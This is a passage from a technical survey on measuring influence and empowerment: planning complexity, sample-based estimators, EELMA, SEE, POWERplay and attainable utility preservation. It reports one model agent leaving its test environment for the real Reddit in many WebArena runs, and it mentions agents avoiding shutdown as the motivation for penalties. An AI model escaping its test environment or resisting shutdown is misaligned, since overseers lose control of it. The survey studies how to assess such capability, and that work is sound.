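Planning from such rules can't always be done in polynomial time. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with a sufficient probability is *EXPTIME-complete*. This means that the problem can be solved in exponential time, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some of those problems provably need more than polynomial time, so no polynomial algorithm for planning can exist, because it would solve them too. Unlike most hardness results, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

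The table lists this and related results. "Table" means that the input lists all states, and "rules" means that the input is a compact description. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

| Who plans, and what they see | Input | Time limit | Complexity | Polynomial algorithm? |
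|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, sees the state | Table | With or without | P-complete | Yes |
| One agent, sees nothing | Table | Fewer steps than states | NP-complete | Not if P ≠ NP |
| One agent, sees part of the state | Table | Fewer steps than states | PSPACE-complete | Not if P ≠ PSPACE |
| One agent, sees the state | Rules | Polynomially many steps | PSPACE-complete | Not if P ≠ PSPACE |
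| One agent, sees the state | Rules | None | EXPTIME-complete | No |
| Two or more cooperating agents, each with its own partial view | Table | Fewer steps than states | NEXP-complete | No |
| Three or more cooperating agents whose views together reveal the state | Table | Fewer steps than states | NEXP-complete | No |
| One agent, sees part of the state | Table or rules | None | Undecidable | No algorithm at all |

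*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the results for several agents. These results matter for measuring what a group of people could achieve together, because members of a group rarely have the same information.

The proof shows that the difficulty arises because a short game can require a very large plan. In the proof, two agents play a game about tiling a square board, under rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each agent sees the position of one square and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other agent sees. They are penalized if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. They can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if a valid tiling of the whole board exists and both follow it. The game reveals the positions one binary digit at a time, so a board with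 about a million squares on each side takes only 80 steps, but the agents' plan must cover about a trillion squares.

If the members of the group always had the same information, they could plan as one agent. More limited communication may not help as much. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that letting agents send each other messages didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they studied.

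The last row of the table comes from *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. When the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and the horizon is infinite or has no fixed limit, no program can decide correctly in every case whether a policy exists whose value meets a given threshold. This holds even with a discount factor, but discounting makes it harmless in practice. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to a value of at most 10. An assessor can ignore those steps unless the value is almost exactly at the threshold.

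### From planning to influence

These theorems are about planning, but a general method for computing influence would also solve planning problems. If the reward distribution for average optimal value contains only one reward function, the average is the optimal value for that function, which is what a planner computes. Similarly, if a fully rational person has only two goals, g and its opposite, and g isn't yet true, their goal-attainment power is log₂(1 + C(g)^ζ), where C(g) is the best discounted chance of attaining g. Anyone who knows their power can therefore work out C(g).

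Suppose nothing in the world happens by chance, the only outcomes are "goal reached" and "goal not reached", and the agent can always avoid the goal. Its empowerment is then 1 bit if some plan reaches the goal and 0 bits if none does, so computing empowerment is at least as hard as deciding whether such a plan exists. Without chance, planning from rules is PSPACE-complete instead of EXPTIME-complete, so this argument rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for empowerment only if P ≠ PSPACE, which is unproven.

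The unconditional result is also less relevant to the other two measures than it first seems, because it relies on plans that may run for exponentially many steps. Littman and colleagues note that expressing the same problems with discounted rewards may require a discount factor γ exponentially close to 1. With 100 facts, 1 − γ could be about 10⁻³⁰. An assessor who uses γ = 0.9 looks about ten steps ahead. That is closer to the row for polynomially many steps, where hardness depends on P ≠ PSPACE, which almost all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

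The theorems also don't cover every special case. A method that works only for independent, uniform rewards doesn't have to solve arbitrary planning problems, so it might be fast.

### A capacity that no program can compute

Empowerment is a channel capacity, and Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2020), in *Shannon Meets Turing*, proved that no algorithm can compute the capacity of every *finite-state channel*. In such a channel, the output depends on the current input and on an internal state, which earlier inputs and outputs can affect. For example, a builder's reliability might depend on how tired the last job left them. An earlier proof required at least 10 inputs and 62 states, but theirs requires only two inputs, two outputs and two states.

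Boche and colleagues also showed that channel capacity cannot be approximated in general. For some channels, computable lower and upper bounds on the capacity never converge to the same value.

This does not make empowerment uncomputable, because it concerns a different quantity. The capacity of a finite-state channel is a long-run rate, defined as the limit of the largest mutual information between n inputs and n outputs, divided by n, as n grows. For any particular n, the calculation involves finitely many sequences, and Blahut–Arimoto can do it. But no algorithm can determine, for every channel, how large n must be for the result to come within a given distance of the limit.

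An agent's n-step empowerment in a finite world covers a fixed number of steps, n. The action sequences are the inputs to a channel, the possible final states are its outputs, and one finite table connects them. This channel has no memory and is used once, and Boche and colleagues confirm that capacity is computable when a channel has only one internal state. Their non-computability theorem would matter only to an assessor who defined influence as bits per step over an unlimited future. For everyone else, the obstacle is the size of the table, which can also make exact computation impossible in practice.

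### Hard in the worst case

Complexity theorems describe the hardest cases, and the town may not be one of them. If Q decides whether to build each of 100 roads, one per year, and the builders obey, Q has 100 bits of influence. This is easy to compute even though there are about 10³⁰ possible road networks, because each decision affects only its own road, so the bits add up. Decisions in real towns are less independent, but most parts of a town affect only a few others. Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of cooperative problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, and gave polynomial algorithms for two of them.

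People also can't carry out arbitrarily complicated plans. Littman and colleagues point out that the only successful plan may be too long for anyone to write down, and then its existence hardly matters. If the assessor counts only plans no larger than the description of the world, the complexity drops. For one agent that sees the state and plans from rules, the problem goes from EXPTIME-complete to PSPACE-complete for plans with loops, and lower still for plans without them. When the agent sees only part of the state and has no time limit, the problem goes from undecidable to PSPACE-complete. The value computed from these plans alone is a lower bound on the full measure, and is probably more relevant for people.

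Programs also find good plans in worlds with far too many states to list. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. Strong play shows that a player can do at least that well, but it doesn't rule out a better strategy.

Rough answers aren't always easier to get than exact ones. Suppose a door has a keypad with ten digits and a 20-digit code, and someone who gets through can choose among 1,024 outcomes. There are again 10²⁰ sequences. If the code is written in the model, a program can read it. If the model contains only a complicated rule for checking codes, the program may have to search. After it tries a billion random codes, its chance of having found the right one is only one in 100 billion, so it will almost certainly report 0 bits. The exact answer for an agent with time to enter the code and then choose is about 10 bits, so allowing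 an error of a few bits wouldn't help.

The exact figure is the same for a stranger who has never seen the code as for the owner, as with the remote control's unlabelled buttons. For most purposes, the failed search describes the stranger better than the exact figure does, but only if the stranger is no better at searching than the assessor's program. An AI system that can work out the code from the rule has the 10 bits, and an assessor with a weaker program will miss them.

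The theorems therefore still allow useful lower bounds, since any good plan gives one. But under the conditions in the table, they rule out a fast method that gives a tight upper bound in every world. To prove that an AI system can't get past the door, the assessor would have to show that none of the 10²⁰ codes opens it. If the door's rule is simple enough, there may be a short proof, but for other doors there may be no quicker way than trying every code.

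## Estimating empowerment from samples and learned models

An assessor who can't list every state can estimate empowerment from samples instead. The agent acts many times, someone records each action and what followed, and a program uses the record to estimate the mutual information between the two. Most methods that researchers have built for larger worlds since 2015 work this way, provided they have enough samples.

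### How many bits a record can support

Mutual information compares how often an action and a result occur together with how often they would if they were paired at random. If Q controls 30 bits of the road layout, a random decision matches a random layout about once in a billion pairings. An assessor who draws a thousand random pairings will almost certainly see no match, but would probably also see none if the rate were one in 10,000, which corresponds to only 13 bits.

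McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can avoid this problem without assumptions about the world. In one version of their result, the assessor knows exactly how often each real pair occurs and has N random pairings for comparison. In a second, hypothetical world, one random pairing in N is secretly drawn from the real pairs. Each real pair is then at most N times as common in reality as among the pairings, so the true figure is at most log₂ N bits. But there is at least a 1/4 chance that none of the N draws comes from the real pairs, in which case the data look the same in both worlds. A method that rarely overstates the figure in any world can therefore almost never report more than log₂ N bits. To report 30 bits, it needs 2³⁰ samples, or about a billion.

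McAllester and Stratos admit that this setting is awkward, since few people would know the joint frequencies and not the separate ones. Their main theorem covers an assessor who has only N observed pairs, and its cap is looser, at 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7 bits. This cap rules out a report of 30 bits only when there are fewer than about 2,700 pairs, so a billion samples is not a proven minimum for every method, though 2,700 may not be enough. Under both theorems, however, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of bits. If Q makes 100 independent road decisions, which come to 100 bits, even the looser theorem requires about 90 trillion pairs.

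Calculating the same 100 bits from a model of the town took one line of arithmetic. The theorems apply only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. An assessor who assumes that the roads don't affect one another can estimate each road's single bit from a few dozen trials and add up the results, but the total is reliable only if that assumption is true.

### Picking the true outcome from a line-up

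*Contrastive estimation* uses random pairings directly. A program receives an action, the state that really followed, and k − 1 states from elsewhere in the record. It gives each of the k candidates a positive weight, and training raises the weight of the true one relative to the rest. The estimate is the average of

log₂ [ k × (weight of the true state) / (total weight of all k candidates) ].

The true state can't have more than all of the weight, so with k candidates the estimate never exceeds log₂ k, however good the program is. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 10 bits. An official with 100 bits of empowerment and one with 12 would both get estimates of 10 bits or less.

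McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on artificial data with a known answer. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps and received 128 samples per step. Here are some of their results, converted to bits:

| Estimator | True value 6.0 | True value 26.6 | True value 153.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, 128 candidates | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Donsker–Varadhan bound | 3.9 | 14.8 | 89.4 |
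| Difference of entropies | 6.0 | 26.5 | 150.3 |

The contrastive estimate cannot exceed log₂ 128 = 7 bits. The Donsker–Varadhan bound has no built-in cap, but its training was so unstable that McAllester and Stratos don't consider its high estimates typical.

The last row is their own proposal. One model predicts the result without knowing the action, another predicts it from the action, and the estimate is how many fewer bits it takes to encode the result when the action is known. This comes close to the true value in all three cases, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because it subtracts one overestimate from another. When they shuffled pairs of English and German sentences, so that the true value was about zero, the method gave −2.6 bits. They also tuned every estimator to get as close as possible to the true value, which someone measuring real influence doesn't have.

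### Guessing the action from the result

A *variational* method trains a decoder, a program that sees the result and guesses the action. Write H(A) for the number of bits needed to describe the action, and H(A|S) for the number still needed once the result S is known. Then I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A|S). Calculating H(A|S) requires the true probability p(a|s) of each action given the result, which is usually unknown. The decoder supplies a guess, q(a|s). Putting the guess in place of the truth gives

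I(A; S) = H(A) + E[ log₂ q(a|s) ] + gap,

where the gap is the average of log₂ p(a|s) − log₂ q(a|s). This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Leaving out the gap therefore gives a lower bound, which equals the true value only if the decoder is perfect.

For Q with the builders who reverse one decision in ten, the true figure is 0.53 bits. A decoder that is 90 per cent confident in the decision that the site suggests gives this figure. Both underconfidence and overconfidence lower the estimate, to 0.36 bits at 70 per cent confidence and 0.32 at 99 per cent. But the assessor who put 99 per cent straight into the formula for capacity got 0.92 bits. The decoder's protection against overestimates depends on testing it with fresh data, since it can score above the true figure on the records it learned from.

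In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Mohamed and Rezende used neural networks for the decoder and for the search over action distributions. Their program took small images of mazes as input and estimated empowerment over five steps. In worlds of at most 400 states, they could compare its estimates with exact values from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and in one of these worlds the estimates accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the exact values. They had to limit how random the actions could be to keep the search from diverging.

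### Treating the world as linear

If the later state is a linear function of the actions plus normally distributed noise, the capacity has a formula. Suppose an agent has several independent controls, where control i moves the result by gᵢ per unit of action and the noise has a variance of 1. Let pᵢ be the variance of the actions on control i, and let the variances add up to at most P. Then

capacity = max of ½ Σ log₂(1 + gᵢ² pᵢ).

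The best allocation is pᵢ = w − 1/gᵢ² wherever that is positive and zero elsewhere, with the level w set so that the allocations sum to P. Engineers call this *water-filling*, because water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor fills the deepest parts first. With two controls of strength 2 and 1 and P = 1, the level is 1.125. The stronger control gets 0.875 of the variance and the weaker 0.125, for a total of 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 for an even split. If P is 0.75 or less, the weaker control gets nothing.

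Most interesting environments are not linear, so *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) trains neural networks to convert states and action sequences into representations that are linearly related. Using only images, this method learned to assign a pendulum the highest empowerment when upright and swung it up, while Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give the upright position a high value. Zhao and Lu's method also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, using a horizon of 64 steps.

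This approach has two drawbacks as a measurement. A poor linear fit can make the estimate too high or too low, so the estimate isn't a bound. The number of bits also depends on the scale of the learned code. If a network doubles all its code values while the noise stays the same, the estimate rises even though the agent can't do anything new. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the shapes of empowerment maps after rescaling them. The rescaled maps are enough to control a pendulum, but they don't give the agent's empowerment in bits.

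### Counting skills that can be told apart

The remaining approach gives the agent labels, as in Ji and colleagues' definition, and measures how many different labels an observer could recover from where the agent ends up. In *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) tested it in a world where an agent can carry an object around, but after every action the agent moves to the corresponding spot in one of four rooms, chosen at random. They estimated 12.4 bits, or about 5,400 distinguishable skills.

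Such a search usually needs a simulator, because scoring one set of skills takes many attempts from the same starting state, and the program has to score thousands of slightly different sets. When Levy and colleagues gave an earlier algorithm the true simulator, it found 12.6 bits in the four-room world, but with a simulator it had learned from data, it found 2.6. The learned simulator often failed to reproduce the four separate places where the agent could land, and that error removed all but about a thousandth of the skills. In a deterministic world where a car has to climb a hill, the algorithm found 8.8 bits with the true simulator and 8.7 with the learned one.

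Levy and colleagues' own method predicts a short code for the final state rather than full observations. It penalises skills that get different codes but end in the same state. Because each skill fixes its actions in advance, they recommend the method only for short horizons.

### EELMA: influence in a log of text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) applies contrastive estimation to AI agents that read and write text. Its method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment as the information the agent's next action carries about the state at a random later time, given the present state, averaged over the states the agent visits. EELMA needs only a log of what the agent saw and did, not a simulator, rewards or a list of goals.

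Unlike a grid, text can describe the same state in different ways. A program that counts strings would treat "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states. EELMA uses a pretrained language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, and further training moves descriptions with the same consequences closer together. EELMA then learns two contrastive scores for how well a later observation fits the present, only one of which takes the action into account. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

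Both scores come from lower bounds, but the difference between them is not a lower bound. If the score without the action falls further below its true value than the score with the action does, the difference is too high. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such an error can remain, and some of their estimates are negative, although mutual information cannot be.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on a 5×5 grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Across individual states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the reference values was between 0.80 and 0.94. The reference values are "exact" only in a loose sense, because they were counted from transitions in recorded runs instead of calculated from the rules. Rank correlation also doesn't measure differences in scale. EELMA's average estimate was 11 per cent higher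 than the counted value on the grid (0.149 bits against 0.134) and 24 per cent lower for the puzzle (0.223 bits against 0.295).

To test whether wording matters, they had a small language model paraphrase every observation. EELMA's typical error per state stayed low, at 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 on the puzzle, while direct counting was off by 0.30 and 0.44. But in another comparison, EELMA's average for the puzzle fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025 after paraphrasing. An error of 0.13 per state is hard to reconcile with an average that is 0.27 too low, unless the two calculations weight the states differently. Some of the paraphrases were also unclear. In one, a peg "has the third ring", which could refer to more than one disk, and no estimator can recover information that the text has lost. EELMA is therefore robust to paraphrase on the grid, but its robustness on the puzzle is doubtful.

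The result also depends on the tasks. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, so the agents had reasons to act differently in similar situations. An agent with one fixed goal and a settled way of reaching it would score close to zero, as P would by always painting bridges red.

### When EELMA's score rises for the wrong reason

Song and colleagues hoped that empowerment would track general ability, and it did in the small games. When they stopped agents from reasoning step by step before acting, estimated empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and rewards fell too. They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relationship on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps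 because its tasks required reasoning about prices more than navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of variety in the agents' behaviour had even lower correlations with reward, at 0.16 or below.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the copy of Reddit, but its empowerment score was about as high as those of better models. In 43 of its 106 runs, it had left the test environment, mostly for the real Reddit. The outside pages raised its score by adding to the variety of states its actions led to. This distorts the score as a measure of ability, but less clearly as a measure of influence, because an agent that can leave its test environment does have more influence than one that can't, and a safety assessor would want to know that it can.

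EELMA's failure on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, cannot be excused in the same way. In the airline tasks, its empowerment estimates for the three model sizes were 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. In the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid tool calls, each of which produced its own error message, and EELMA counted each message as a different outcome. An assessor could merge all error messages into one outcome, but would first have to notice the problem, and a large log may contain many similar ones.

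EELMA did better at spotting important moments. In a modified shopping site, agents had to find a username and password on another page before they could use the administrator's tools. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The difference was clear for passwords, but there were too few invalid usernames to tell whether it held for them. EELMA was given no information that logging in mattered. The number of bits doesn't have to be right for this kind of screening, because a high score only prompts someone to look.

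### SEE: learning the skills first

EELMA measures what an agent does, whereas Ji and colleagues try to measure what it could do. Their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which they used in their ant and Crafter experiments, trains two policies together. The skill policy receives a random label and learns to act so that a classifier can identify the label from the starting state and a random later state. The other policy learns to reach states from which the skills are easy to tell apart. In each training episode, this second policy moves the agent for 100 steps, and then the skill policy takes over. The agent therefore practises skills in places it has learned to reach, instead of always from the same start. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the ant no longer found the centre of its arena.

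SEE estimates empowerment in a state by averaging the expected classifier score over eight random skills. If the classifier and the predicted scores are accurate, this average is at most the effective empowerment of the skills, which is at most the potential empowerment of the state. The score is contrastive and compares the true label with 1,023 random ones, so it cannot exceed log₂(1,024) = 10 bits.

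Ji and colleagues ran SEE on the ant arena, a robotic gripper with three cubes, and Crafter, where the agent observes 1,345 numbers and has 17 actions. The gripper moved behind the cubes and stayed there, and its skills knocked them in different directions. In Crafter, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made tools. It also learned to fight or avoid zombies, and early in training it built a shelter from plants and tables. The 7 to 8 achievements mentioned earlier took a billion steps of training.

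In the ant and gripper worlds, the baselines were the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues. Both left the ant almost motionless when the measure covered all its variables. When the measure covered only the ball, neither reached it consistently, and Zhao and colleagues' method sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the robot can do less with it. Neither baseline had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. The original implementations might have performed better, though the gap in behaviour was large.

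Whether SEE's numbers are accurate is a separate question, because Ji and colleagues judge it by behaviour and not against exact values. Several of their tests show the two coming apart:

- In the ant arena, the strict version of SEE, which conditions on the starting state, was the one that found high mutual information in tiny movements. The standard version for robots adds noise to the states and uses many points along each run as starting states. This gives better behaviour but departs from the definition.
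- The more flexible classifier, which made the behaviour worse, gave higher estimates in the same arena. When only the ball counted, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version.
- In Crafter the opposite happened. There, the strict version worked best, and with the looser one the estimate collapsed although the agent still reached many achievements.

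The term that makes the classifier's score a lower bound discourages exploration, so SEE leaves it out at first and phases it in during training. The most successful Crafter agent was trained without the term throughout and reached more than nine achievements, but its scores were the least useful for measurement because they no longer estimated a lower bound. Ji and colleagues also warn that magnitudes from different methods aren't comparable, so an assessor comparing two parties would have to use exactly the same set-up for both.

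### From one agent to a society

EELMA and SEE both take one agent with a known list of actions and treat everyone else as part of its surroundings, so neither measures the influence of a population in an open society. A population has no single stream of actions, and people achieve much of what they do by persuading, employing or voting for others. Song and colleagues say their measure doesn't capture indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions.

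Applying SEE to a society would require experiments that no society could allow. At one decision per second, a person would need about 32 years to take a billion steps. In Crafter, the program also copied the game's state and tried new skills from the copy, but nobody can copy the state of a country. Even if people agreed to practise powers they never normally use, doing so would change the society during the measurement.

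EELMA requires only a log, so it is the easier of the two to use outside a laboratory, particularly for AI agents whose developers already record everything they do. Records of what people do are much less complete. Suppose a government has made one major decision a year for fifty years and, generously, that each year was an independent repeat of the same situation. By McAllester and Stratos's main theorem, an assessor who assumes nothing further can't reliably report more than about 18 bits from those fifty pairs of decision and outcome, whatever the government's true influence.

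## Estimating attainable value, and simpler substitutes

Sampling works better for average optimal value than for empowerment. Empowerment is hard to estimate this way when an agent controls many bits, because matching pairs of action and result become too rare to show up among random pairings. Average optimal value is an average over goals, so a program can estimate it by drawing goals at random, planning for each one and averaging how well the plans do.

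### How many goals to draw

For P, each draw gives the four colours random rewards between 0 and 1, and the program records the highest. A single result typically differs from the true average of 0.80 by about 0.16. Averaging more draws reduces this error in proportion to the square root of their number, to 0.016 after 100 draws and 0.0016 after 10,000. With 100 draws for each official, the gap of 0.13 between P and Q is more than four times its standard error, which is enough to rank them.

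The number of sampled goals needed to guarantee a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the world. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and a quantity in that range has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. A thousand draws therefore give a standard error of at most 0.016. Comparing POWER between dates takes fewer draws if the same goals are used for both. For example, suppose the council gives Q a third option, which raises Q's POWER from 0.67 to 0.75. If the two old options keep the same rewards in both calculations, the program needs less than a third of the draws that separate samples would require.

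Nearly all the computation goes into planning, since every draw poses a new planning problem. An imperfect planner also biases the estimate downward, because its plans can be worse than the best plan but never better. If the planner overlooks one of P's four tins on every draw, the average comes out at 0.75 instead of 0.80. Taking a million draws would not correct this error and would make the assessor more certain of the wrong number. The bias may also differ between parties. A planner that can pick a colour but is poor at planning a ten-year sequence of roads would lead the assessor to underestimate Q's influence but not P's.

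The bias is downward only if the program scores each plan by running it in the model. If it uses the planner's forecast instead, the result can be too high, because planners tend to select options whose value they have overestimated.

### One goal in a million

Sampling fails when attainable goals are rare. Suppose a list contains a billion goals, and a person can attain 1,000 of them for certain and none of the others. Their goal-attainment power is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A program that draws 1,000 goals at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of drawing none that the person can attain. It then estimates the sum as zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. In the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases, it usually draws one attainable goal, and scaling up from 1,000 draws to a billion goals gives an estimate of about 20 bits rather than 10. Estimating the sum to within about 10 per cent would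 take about 100 million draws.

A plain average hides this failure because the estimate, zero, is very close to the true share of attainable goals, one in a million. The difference matters when someone takes a logarithm or compares two people by a ratio.

One remedy is to simulate many runs and use the states where they end as goals, correcting for how often the simulation produces each one. This finds attainable goals quickly, but only those that the simulated behaviour reaches. If the person has to enter a 20-digit code to open a door, the simulation will miss everything behind it.

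### POWERplay

In 2022, the company Gladstone AI released POWERplay, a free Python tool for estimating POWER. It draws a reward for every state, solves the planning problem by value iteration and averages the results. Because value iteration is nearly exact, the planner adds almost no bias. Gladstone AI hoped that a graduate student who knew a little Python could start reproducing its experiments within an hour.

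The method needs a list of states, and the list grows quickly with the number of agents. A maze with 220 cells has 220 states for one agent, 48,400 for two and more than 10 million for three.

With two agents, the calculation also depends on how each responds to the other. A Nash equilibrium may not be unique, as the lamp with two switches showed, so POWERplay trains the agents in a fixed order instead of solving for one. It draws a reward function for a "human" and one for an "AI". The human first learns the best policy against an AI that moves at random. The program then freezes the human's policy, lets the AI learn its best response, and calculates how well each agent does. This always gives a definite answer, but the simulated human never adapts to the trained AI. People who adapted to the same AI would do at least as well, so the human's figure is probably too low.

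On a 3×3 grid, the two agents could share a cell and could not block each other. Yet when their rewards were independent, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5. The correlation between their POWER rose to zero only when their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

### Getting by with fewer plans

In larger worlds, solving each goal separately takes too long. An alternative is to train one neural network that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Many goals share most of their plan. For example, you might have to cross the same bridge to reach any destination across a river, and the network has to learn that part only once. But the network may do badly on goals unlike those it was trained on, and an assessor could easily mistake its failure for the person's lack of power.

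Some purposes need only a handful of goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes *attainable utility preservation*, a method for stopping an AI agent from causing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. The agent receives a reward R for its task and a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of other, "auxiliary" goals:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × average of | Uᵢ(s, a) − Uᵢ(s, do nothing) |.

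Uᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent could attain for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty covers both gains and losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost any goal.

In small grid worlds, Turner used 30 random auxiliary goals by default but found that five were enough. In SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, a single goal worked. Random rewards for every possible view would have been far too hard to learn, so the program first trained a network to compress each view into one number, which it used as the reward. Across four tasks, the penalty reduced side effects by between a quarter and almost three quarters compared with the same learning algorithm without it. Goals based on more than one such number were harder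 to learn and mostly gave worse results, which suggests that planning was again what limited performance.

Turner suspects that so few goals suffice because the attainable values of different goals rise and fall together. Destroying something usually makes many goals harder to achieve. The method also only has to detect a change, which is easier than measuring the level. If P loses three of the four tins, a single random goal has a 75 per cent chance of revealing the loss, because it fails only when the remaining colour is the best one for that goal. With five goals the chance is 99.9 per cent. But if P loses only one tin, five goals reveal it 76 per cent of the time, and if Q loses one of 1,024 possible road networks, even 30 goals reveal it only 3 per cent of the time. A few random goals can therefore warn of large losses, but they would miss a gradual loss of options.

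Another obstacle to using the method for people is that, as Heitzig and Potham point out, it measures what the AI agent could still do, not what the people around it could do.

### Learning people's power in two phases

Heitzig and Potham designed a two-phase learning method that does measure people's power. It is for worlds with too many states for backward induction.

In the first phase, the program simulates many attempts to learn how each person would pursue each possible goal. The modelled people plan for the worst action that the AI system's commitments allow, so their behaviour doesn't depend on what the system will actually do. The program can therefore finish this phase before starting the next one.

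In the second phase, the model of people stays fixed and the AI system acts in the simulated world, while the program periodically draws new goals for people. The program simultaneously learns how likely each person is to attain each goal given the AI system's current behaviour, how much power this amounts to, and which actions of the AI system lead to more power later. To estimate the sum over goals, it takes a sampled goal, raises the estimated chance of attaining it to the power ζ, and multiplies the result by the number of goals. If attainable goals are rare, this estimate has the problem described above.

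Squaring adds an error in the other direction. Suppose a person attains every goal with probability 0.1, and the program estimates each probability from ten simulated attempts. The true square is 0.01, but the squared estimates average 0.019, because an overestimate raises the square by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. The reported power is then almost 1 bit too high. Longer training reduces the noise, but any that remains pushes the figure upward.

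Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to settle on an answer reliably, but they are less sure about the second. In that phase, what people can attain depends on the AI system's behaviour, which in turn depends on the estimates of what people can attain. In simpler planning problems, each update is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeated updates must end at the same answer whatever the starting estimates. The second phase lacks that guarantee, but it helps that the AI system doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action, because a small error in the estimates then changes its behaviour only a little.

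Another idea is to start from a case with only one solution, such as a person who acts completely at random, and follow that solution while gradually raising the accuracy parameter β. Heitzig and Potham found that, in their example of a person who can stay in a good state or leave it forever, this solution disappears at β ≈ 0.78. To continue, the program would have to trace the curve of solutions back to a lower β and then forward again along a different branch.

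The test of the two-phase method used a small grid world with one person, one robot, a key and a locked door that the person can't open. The person wants to reach a cell behind the door, but the robot isn't told this and treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so the person could pass.

This is encouraging, since nobody had rewarded the robot for any of those steps. But a method that worked only 55 per cent of the time would succeed in all five runs about once in 20 tries. The world was also small enough for the program to store its estimates in a table, so the test didn't involve the neural networks that a larger world would need. The robot's behaviour shows only that the estimates ranked the important actions correctly. It would have behaved the same way if every estimate had been 3 bits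 too high.

In the later version of their work, Heitzig and Potham focus on the theory and leave scalable estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

### Where random behaviour ends up

Because planning takes so much computation, some researchers avoid it. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed running simulations in which a person acts at random, then measuring the variance of the person's final positions. This variance tracks how open the person's immediate surroundings are. If a box blocks the only way out of a corner, the final positions are close together, and moving the box spreads them out.

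Variance measures how spread out outcomes are, though, not how many there are. Suppose one person can stand only at the two ends of a 100-metre street, while another can stand at any of its 101 one-metre marks. If both choose at random, the first person's position has a variance of 2,500 square metres and the second's has a variance of 850. But the first person has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 6.7.

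Random behaviour also rarely gets far. Someone who takes 100 one-metre steps left or right at random usually ends up about 10 metres from the start. Fences 50 metres away on both sides would halve the distance they could walk on purpose, but a random walker would reach a fence in fewer than one in a million runs.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues tested this substitute against their own method, which estimates effective empowerment by contrastive learning. An assistant moved blocks on a grid to help a simulated person reach a goal. With two blocks, the two methods ended up performing about equally well, and the variance-based one learned faster. With five or more blocks, the variance-based method did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 5, compared with 69 for a random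 assistant and 91 for the new method. Myers and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, but a score so far below random suggests that maximising the variance can hinder the person being helped.

### Immediate choices and predictable text

Counting the choices at the next step is simpler still. This tracks local freedom of action and needs no model of the future, but it ignores where the choices lead. A prisoner who can choose among 20 meals has more immediate choices than a judge who can only convict or acquit. The count also falls when people commit to something they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer holiday options after having a child. An assistant would be wrong to discourage them from having the child just to preserve their number of options.

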